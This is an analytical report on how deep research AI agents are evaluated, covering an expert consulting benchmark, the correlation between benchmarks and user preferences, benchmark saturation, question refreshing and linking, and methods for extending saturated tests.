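*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) used a form of expert acceptance to evaluate OpenAI's o3-deep-research, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 with web search on 70 management consulting tasks. Experts wrote the tasks, and each includes two to four client files.

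Many of the tasks contain planted traps. In one, the agent must compare a telecom company's call centre with the best in its industry. The headline figure for top performers is 5.5 minutes per call, but a footnote in another file corrects this to 6.2. The company averages 6.8 minutes, so an agent that misses the footnote reports a gap of 1.3 minutes instead of 0.6.

Each response faces about 15 yes-or-no checks. A former consultant also scores it from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution precision (whether the calculations and other operations are correct) and format. The combined score is

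S = 0.5V + 0.5 × (100r/3)

where V is the percentage of checks passed and r is the average expert score. If any of the five expert scores is zero, S is zero. To be accepted, a response needs a V of at least 80%, an r of at least 2.5 and no zeros.

| Measure | o3-deep-research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 60.2% | 58.2% | 48.6% |
| Average expert score (0 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.55 |
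| Responses with at least one zero | 10.0% | 30.0% | 41.4% |
| Combined score | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| Combined score without the zero rule | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Accepted | 15.7% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

On the combined score, o3 beats Claude by 22.9 points, far more than chance would explain, though about half of that lead comes from the zero rule. On acceptance, o3 succeeded on 11 tasks and the other two agents on nine each, a gap too small to be evidence of a difference. The combined score would give a developer comparing agents a clear winner, but all three usually fail to produce reports that a firm could send straight to clients.

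By Asthana and colleagues' own counts, all 35 of o3's zeros fell on seven responses, so each of those responses scored zero on everything. This seems to contradict their description of o3 as an agent that fails "proportionally rather than catastrophically". The seven responses also passed almost none of their checks, and may have been technical failures.

Claude's low score may be partly due to its setup, since it was a general model with a search tool and the other two agents were products built for research. A language model that classified the graders' comments found signs that Claude hadn't read the client files on 27 tasks, compared with three for o3 and four for Gemini.

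Developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The paper has no results for them, so its acceptance rates describe an earlier generation of agents.

### How the threshold changes the conclusion

The acceptance rate depends heavily on where the line is drawn. The table applies the requirements one after another to all 210 responses.

| Requirement | Responses that meet it |
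|---|---|
| At least 80% of checks passed | 59 (28%) |
| Also, every expert score is at least 2 ("adequate") | 42 (20%) |
| Also, the average expert score is at least 2.5 | 29 (14%) |

A response with two 3s and three 2s averages 2.4, so it fails even though the expert found nothing inadequate. Thirteen responses failed only because of this last requirement. The rule can also be too lenient because it doesn't require a response to pass the check on its final recommendation.

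The agents mostly succeeded on different tasks. At least one agent produced an acceptable response on 25 of the 70 tasks (36%), but no task had acceptable responses from all three. A firm that ran all three could therefore get acceptable responses on much more than 14% of tasks, if its staff could recognise them.

Nor does a low acceptance rate mean that an agent saves no time. Suppose a report takes a consultant eight hours to write and an agent's draft takes one hour to check. If the consultant starts again whenever the draft is unacceptable, the expected time with an acceptance rate of a is

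1 + 8(1 − a)

At a 14% acceptance rate, the expected time is 7.9 hours, so the agent saves almost no time. But if the consultant can repair a rejected draft in four hours, the expected time falls to 4.4 hours. Some rejected responses may have been easy to repair. Of the 17 that passed enough checks but had at least one expert score below 2, 12 had only one score that low, and for three of those it was the format score. The benchmark doesn't measure repair time, which may matter more to a firm than the acceptance rate.

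The grading is also uncertain. One expert graded each response and a second only checked whether the grades were defensible, so we don't know how many verdicts would change if another expert graded independently. The paper's appendix gives acceptance rates of 9.5%, 9.5% and 21.4%, which contradict its main results and seem to be left over from an earlier version.

### Do benchmark rankings match user preferences?

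In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a public website to compare search models. Users asked whatever they liked, saw answers from two unnamed models, and voted for the one they preferred. The site gathered over 12,000 votes on 13 models in seven weeks.

The team also tested ten of the models on 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. All ten scored between 89% and 93%, yet their share of user votes ranged from 29% to 67%. GPT-4o-mini with search came last with users but got 91.2% on SimpleQA, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first with users. SimpleQA was too easy to be a good predictor of users' preferences, and BrowseComp was too hard, since all these models scored close to zero on it.

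*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2026) compared several benchmarks with the Search Arena leaderboard of December 2025. BrowseComp had a rank correlation of 0.76 with users' votes across five models, and DeepResearch Bench had 0.40 across four. A similarly named benchmark from the company FutureSearch had −0.90 across six, which would mean users preferred the models it ranked lowest.

These figures are weak evidence for or against any of the benchmarks. The samples are tiny, and the models ranked second to sixth were too close for any benchmark to reliably predict their order. Only 17 rating points separated the second from the sixth, so users would be expected to prefer the second about 52% of the time.

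A related problem affects any comparison limited to the best agents. If r is the correlation between scores and usefulness across all agents, and the leaders' scores are spread u times as widely as everyone's, the expected correlation among the leaders is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If benchmark scores and usefulness in real work have a linear relationship with the same scatter throughout, a correlation of 0.7 across all agents falls to 0.31 among leading agents whose scores have one third of the full group's standard deviation. A saturated benchmark can therefore look useless for choosing among the leaders while still separating them from much weaker agents.

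Studies of long reports give mixed results too. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts compare reports from six systems on computer science questions. The benchmark's ranking of the systems correlated at 0.40 with the experts' ranking, or at 0.70 with Elicit excluded. Reformatting may have made Elicit's reports worse. On individual pairs of reports, the benchmark agreed with an expert 51.6% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time. These rates look low partly because a verdict of a tie counted as disagreement unless both sides gave it.

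The benchmark agreed with experts 57% of the time when they judged answers to questions they had written on their own specialities, and 65% of the time when the questions were only close to their field. Hwang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges resemble near-experts more than deep experts. That is plausible, but with 60 and 75 comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance. In another small check, five volunteers ranked systems on five queries and picked the same top three as *MiroEval*.

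More recent evidence suggests that the grading method is part of the problem. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the VERITAS team) took 40 tasks from three report benchmarks, including DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics, and collected blind human preferences on 80 pairs of reports. The benchmarks' own grading methods matched the human preference, including ties, for 64% of the pairs. An LLM judge that directly compared the two reports matched it for 84%. The judge models differed, which could account for some of the gap.

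Wu and colleagues also tested newer agents with a more elaborate method that agreed with people on 86% of the pairs. Kimi K3 scored 78.9 and Claude Opus 5 scored 66.9, although their BrowseComp scores are within half a point. Each model ran in its developer's research product, so the scaffolds may explain part of the difference. Some of the researchers work at Meituan, whose agent came second.

### What preferences miss

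People can prefer a report without noticing that its citations are wrong. Miroyan and colleagues checked the citations in about 800 conversations and estimated how each type of citation was associated with winning users' votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Users also tended to prefer longer answers. These are correlations, so answers with more citations may also have been better in other ways, but users showed no sign of penalising citations that didn't support the text.

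The grading system in *CompareDR* can check important claims against outside sources and use the findings in its scores. It agreed with people on 69 of the 80 pairs of reports whether or not it used those findings. The checks may rarely have changed a verdict, or the people comparing reports may not have noticed the same errors. Better fact-checking may therefore bring no visible gain when a grading system is judged by how often it agrees with people's preferences.

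Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute points out that non-specialists have the most trouble detecting errors in polished, well-structured output. A benchmark that perfectly predicts users' preferences could therefore reward agents for hiding their mistakes. Preferences are better evidence about things users can judge for themselves, such as whether an answer is clear and addresses their question.

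### Evidence from the workplace

A good study of usefulness would randomly assign professionals to work with or without an agent, then have experts grade the results blind. A trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group comes close, but it tested a chatbot, not a research agent. The consultants worked on realistic tasks with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. The study appeared as a working paper in 2023 and in a journal in March 2026.

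Evidence on agents is thinner. A June 2026 study reported that an agent did about fifty times as much work per session as a chatbot and left users more satisfied. But PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* reports that three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity and that the study compared only that company's products. An agent can also do more work per session without producing more usable work.

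*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) observed twelve researchers using AI during a 100-minute session. It had no control group and nobody independently graded the results, so it can suggest problems to investigate but can't show whether AI helped. The registry entry for *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a Harvard trial in a large company, describes a comparison of custom-built agents with standard Microsoft Copilot but gives no results.

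Some evidence about rework comes from coding agents. In a staff survey reported in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 67 people described what had slowed them down. About half mentioned wrong, plausible-but-wrong or low-quality output, and 18% mentioned time spent checking, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. The survey's question about hours saved left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. Studies of research agents could easily leave out this time too, since the person who requests a report may not be the one who finds its mistakes.

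None of these studies compares its outcomes with the tools' benchmark scores, and no other study found for this report does either. It is therefore unknown whether a ten-point gain on a research benchmark saves professionals any time.

### Two explanations for high scores and low acceptance

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84% and 86% on BrowseComp, but experts accepted only 13% of their consulting reports. One explanation is that BrowseComp leaves out much of the job, such as reconciling client files, building a financial model and formatting a document. The expert scores support this. Averaged over the three agents, relevance scored 2.1 out of 3 but execution precision only 1.4, so the agents mostly addressed the right question but made mistakes in the work. Broader tasks would help close the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness. *DRACO* (2026), for example, draws its tasks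 from real requests to Perplexity's research agent, although its scores may still not predict what users can do with the reports.

The other explanation is that the acceptance standard is stricter than real work requires. Managers routinely edit drafts from junior staff, and the planted traps may make these tasks harder than ordinary consulting work. Some checks also allow little leeway. In one task, the agent must choose between a shipping contract fixed at $9.90 million and a variable rate plus fuel, which costs $9.97 million at the example fuel price. A consultant might reasonably say the two cost about the same, but the check accepts only the fixed contract. Still, agents that relied on an outdated fuel price in the client's file would have found the variable rate about $1.7 million cheaper, a mistake a client would care about.

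The first explanation probably accounts for more of the gap. Even without a minimum expert score, 72% of the responses would have failed because they passed too few checks. But the paper reports no results for human consultants on the same tasks. The agents' 14% acceptance rate would clearly fall short of professional work if experienced consultants met the full standard 80% of the time, but the difference would be much smaller if consultants met it only 25% of the time.

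## Can a benchmark be kept informative for longer?

Benchmark makers often hide their questions, ask for open-ended answers or vary the question format to try to make their tests last longer. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found no clear sign that any of these safeguards slows saturation. The 31 open-ended benchmarks were about as saturated as the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice, and the 14 that fill in question templates did not differ significantly from the other 46. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

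Expert-written tests seemed to stay informative longer for their age than crowdsourced ones, and a few, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, still distinguished the top models after long use. This evidence is only suggestive, because the crowdsourced tests were older and experts may choose harder subjects.

### What private questions protect

The finding about private tests rests on only four benchmarks. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would have been inconclusive, because 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated and four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Comparing saturation index values uses more information than counting saturated benchmarks, but with groups of 4 and 56 it would reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. The study therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit from keeping tests private.

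Keeping a benchmark private may be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow saturation. Suppose the top agents all score 95% on a public test and 95% on a private one. Both tests are saturated, but the agents may have found some of the public answers online or memorised them, so the private score is better evidence of skill.

Keeping the questions private gives only partial protection. A model can learn the facts behind a question it has never seen, and a developer's servers receive the questions whenever an outsider tests its agent. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't audit an answer key they can't see. One compromise is to split the questions at random, publish one part and hide the other. If an agent does much better on the public part, leaks are a likely reason.

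### Refreshing the questions

Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks regularly, including by rotating hidden subsets. New questions remove the advantage of having memorised the old ones, especially if they depend on recent facts, as LiveBrowseComp's do. But if agents have become good enough at searching to find 90% of the answers to one kind of question, they will score about 90% on a new set of the same kind. Refreshing a benchmark therefore probably improves its validity more than it extends how long it stays informative.

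Refreshing a benchmark with questions about new facts also takes a lot of work. For LiveBrowseComp's 335 questions, three failed half-hour attempts at each come to about 500 hours, not counting the time spent writing the questions. A team that repeated this every 90 days would be under pressure to check the questions less carefully. Relying on new facts also narrows the test, because much research depends on older sources.

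### Generating research tasks automatically

Language models can write new tasks with much less human labour. In August 2026, *From Simple QA to Deep Research* described a method that turns simple factual questions into research tasks over several rounds. GPT-5.5 plays three roles:

1. The explorer searches the web, answers the current question and records its evidence and reasoning.
2. The formalizer turns the relevant findings into a map of research steps, with facts or conclusions that a grader can check at each step.
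3. The challenger picks out related findings that the map doesn't use yet and writes a harder question that also covers them.

The cycle stops when the map stays the same for two rounds in a row. Each task took an average of about 14 rounds and 265 tool calls. For example, repeated runs that started from the question of who owns the rights to Rubik's Cube branched out into the history of its ownership, puzzle competitions and differences between countries. Each harder question uses only information that the explorer has already found, so there should be a route to the answer. The team kept the 500 tasks with the most steps.

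Each task has three versions (a detailed question, a short everyday question and a research title), all graded with the same rubric. To check whether the rounds made tasks harder, the team tested agents on up to 20 tasks after every round. The average score fell from about 0.93 to 0.29 on the short questions and from 0.95 to 0.40 on the titles. Scores on the detailed questions fell less.

Some of this difficulty comes from having to guess what the rubric covers. The average rubric grew from 14 checkpoints in the first round to 123 in the fifteenth, while the short question left out most of the requirements. An agent can answer such a question well and still lose marks for skipping a side topic. The team reasonably treats working out the scope as part of research, but a user who asked the short question might not want everything in the rubric.

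To validate the rubrics, three researchers spent 182 hours reviewing 100 tasks and reported that all 10,695 checkpoints were reliable. That allows at most about one minute per checkpoint, which is little time to open a source and read it. It is also surprising that they found no errors, since Zhao and colleagues found errors in 5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions they audited. There is better evidence for the grading, since three LLM judges' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.88 to 0.92, though such correlations are easier to achieve when the reports vary widely in quality.

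The table shows scores for seven of the ten models tested.

| Model | Detailed question, with tools | Short question, with tools | Detailed question, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
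| Qwen3-14B | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The benchmark clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but on the short questions the top five models score within 0.01 of each other. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, this part of the test looks stagnated from the start. Memory also accounts for much of the score. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.68 on the detailed questions without any tools, nearly 80% of its score with them. The seed questions come from a set based on Wikipedia, which probably explains part of how well it did without tools.

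A rubric generated automatically from GPT-5.5's research may also favour agents that research the way GPT-5.5 does. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family, leads on the detailed questions, mainly because of the analytical checkpoints. It has no lead on the short questions, so the evidence of favouritism is weak.

Developers can also generate training tasks in much the same way, as Chen and colleagues did for DR Tulu 2. Their agent has only 4 billion parameters but set a record among open research agents on nine of ten benchmarks. An automatic generator can supply new questions indefinitely, but agents trained on similar questions may soon answer them easily.

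### Checking sources at grading time

A stored answer key can go out of date or omit correct answers. Perplexity's *WANDR*, a benchmark released in July 2026, deals with this by checking the agent's sources during grading. Its tasks ask for large sets of records with evidence. One task, judging from its name, is about former heads of research at drug companies. The grading software downloads the pages the agent submitted, matches different names for the same person or organisation, removes duplicates and has a language model judge the entries.

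This can give an agent credit for a correct entry that the task's writers didn't know about. But grading is expensive because the software has to fetch and judge evidence for each new set of results. The project's instructions warn that a full run across all six supported providers can be very expensive, and suggest trying two tasks first.

Rechecking also creates new sources of error, because a page may change after the agent reads it or block the grading software. Checking an agent's submitted entries doesn't reveal which ones it missed, so measuring completeness still requires an estimate of how many exist.

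Perplexity competes on its own benchmark, and the grading software fetches pages through Perplexity's service. That service might be more reliable at opening pages cited by Perplexity's agents than pages cited by other agents, which would give Perplexity an advantage. Outsiders could test this by regrading the same results with another page fetcher.

Before the release, Perplexity reported that its own system scored 0.386 and the next best 0.152, according to posts collected by the news aggregator PulseAugur. Perplexity described the benchmark as far from saturated. Anthropic has since reported 82.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. If the two companies used the same measure, the best score more than doubled within months. Perplexity's competitors can evidently do well on WANDR, but checking sources hasn't kept the benchmark hard for long.

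### Making tasks harder

Benchmark makers can also add steps, files or items. Besides its 52 main office tasks, Artificial Analysis built 25 longer banking tasks with a median of ten source files each. Agents get 350 to 900 turns on a banking task, compared with 108 to 170 on a main task. Long browser tasks are expensive to run, but editing files with code instead of the browser cut the cost of the banking tasks by about 80% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna.

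Making a test longer can make it harder without requiring any new skill. By 11 August 2026, the best configuration OpenRouter had tested on WideSearch, GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search, had an F1 of 84.0% on individual items. Longer tables would keep WideSearch's strict main score low without making any single fact harder to find.

### Comparing cost and consistency

Once agents are equally accurate, evaluators can still compare their cost and speed. In the office test, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 98%, but Artificial Analysis put the average cost per attempt at $0.17 for Terra and $2.90 for Opus. It estimated 1.9 minutes per task for Terra and 7.8 for Opus, based on the amount of text each model wrote and its usual speed.

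Cost figures are easy to collect and help buyers choose between equally accurate agents. But they describe efficiency rather than ability, and developers can change prices without changing the model. Cost comparisons are also hard to interpret when accuracy differs, since an agent that gives up early may cost less to run.

Measuring how consistently an agent succeeds comes closer to measuring its ability. Suppose one agent succeeds in 98% of attempts at every task and another in 96%. If attempts are independent, the first succeeds eight times in a row 85% of the time and the second 72%, so a 2-point gap becomes a 13-point gap. The wider gap is less informative than it looks, because the calculation also magnifies errors in the original rates. Actually running each task eight times adds more information, but it costs eight times as much. The repeats add less when an agent fails the same tasks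 every time, as several did in the office test.

### Linking one version to the next

When a benchmark's questions change, a lower score may mean that the test got harder or that the agent is worse. Educational testers deal with this by putting some of the same questions in both versions, which lets them link the two scales. For example, two versions with 1,000 questions each might share 200.

| Agent and version | Shared questions | Other questions | Total |
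|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A on version 1 | 70% | 82% | 79.6% |
| Agent B on version 2 | 78% | 73% | 74.0% |

Agent B's total is 5.6 points lower, but it did 8 points better on the shared questions, which suggests that the new questions are harder. To estimate B's score on version 1, evaluators can convert percentages to log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the shared questions, B is ahead by logit(0.78) − logit(0.70) = 0.42. Adding 0.42 to A's log-odds on version 1's other questions gives B an expected score of 87% on those questions and about 85% or 86% overall. This assumes that B's advantage is the same on every question. The estimate is also rough because the 95% margin of error on the 8-point difference is about 9 points if the two results are treated as independent. Comparing the agents question by question would usually narrow that margin.

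Linking is riskier for web agents than for school exams. The shared questions are the oldest in the new version, so their answers have had the most time to leak or enter training data. If B has memorized some of these answers, the calculation will overestimate both B's improvement and the difficulty of the new questions. Evaluators should keep the shared questions private, check whether models can answer them without tools, and drop any whose answers have changed.

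A benchmark of recent facts can't reuse questions for long, because they stop being recent. To compare an old version of the benchmark with a new one, its makers can run several older agents on both. If those agents finished training before any of the events in question, a difference between their scores on the two versions mostly reflects a change in the test. This works only while developers still offer the older models. Changes in search results can also affect the comparison unless evaluators use a fixed corpus.

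### When to retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide at the start when they will revise, expand or retire a test. Otherwise, developers can each drop a benchmark when their own results become unflattering. One workable rule would be to stop ranking agents once the leaders' scores differ by less than the margin of error for two rounds of releases, then audit the remaining failures. The makers can add more questions of the same kind if most failures are real mistakes, but should fix the answer key if it caused most of them. A valid test that agents have mastered is still useful for checking that a new version of an agent hasn't lost the skill.

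Developers can even retire a benchmark before releasing it. Artificial Analysis found that the top models had saturated its office test and published the findings instead of launching a benchmark.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, offer a numerical guide. (This is a different team from the two Zhu teams mentioned earlier.) They collected scores on 158 benchmarks from reports on 117 models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Their index combines three measures, each from 0 to 1:

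Health = 0.326D + 0.357H + 0.316U

D measures how well the benchmark separates models, H how much room for improvement remains, and U how widely developers of capable models report it. BrowseComp scores 0.80 on D, 0.33 on H and 0.65 on U, which gives it an overall score of 0.58 and fourth place. Zhu and colleagues suggest using saturated tests only as basic checks.

BrowseComp ranks high despite its saturation among the leading models because D covers all models with reported scores, many of them far behind the best, and the data end before the summer releases. The index is therefore better for finding tests that still separate models in general than for deciding whether a test can rank the top five.

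The index also doesn't measure validity. If an answer key contains errors that no agent can overcome, H counts the lost marks as room for improvement. U rises with popularity, which may only reflect habit. Zhu and colleagues also pool versions of refreshed tests, assuming the versions are equally hard, which linking is meant to check.

As validation, they show that five benchmarks still in use at the frontier average 0.605, compared with 0.225 for seven widely regarded as saturated. The comparison is partly circular, because appearing in recent reports helped define the first group and also raises U. They describe it as a plausibility check rather than proof that the index is accurate.

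### Getting more out of old answers

Evaluators could keep a saturated test and look for differences between answers that earned the same mark. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) does this with saved answers, using LLM judges. For each task, a judge roughly ranks eight models' answers to set up a knockout tournament. A judge then compares two answers at a time, using fixed principles and a checklist that another model makes more specific after each round. In one programming task, the vague instruction to handle untested details became a set of checks, including whether the code rejects 3.0 as an integer.

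The team tried SEAL on four saturated tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge and tool use. Its rankings correlated at 0.83 to 1.00 with those from comparing every pair of answers, and the winner was the same each time. It needed about 12 model calls per task instead of 28. On the coding test, this cut the estimated cost from $174 to $59.

But the full set of comparisons also came from an LLM judge. The results show that SEAL can produce nearly the same ranking with fewer comparisons, but they don't show whether people would agree with that ranking. On the mathematics test, the ranking by accuracy had a correlation of −0.57 with the ranking from the full set of comparisons. This may be noise, since the accuracy scores were close together, but the judge may also have rewarded something other than correctness.

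SEAL would do little for BrowseComp if evaluators saved only the final answers, because two agents that both gave the correct film title would leave judges nothing to compare. Judges could compare the search logs instead, but the score would then measure how an agent searched as well as whether it succeeded. SEAL suits long reports better, though judges' preferences for certain styles would affect those rankings too. Evaluators would need to check a revived benchmark's new rankings against blind expert judgments before relying on it.
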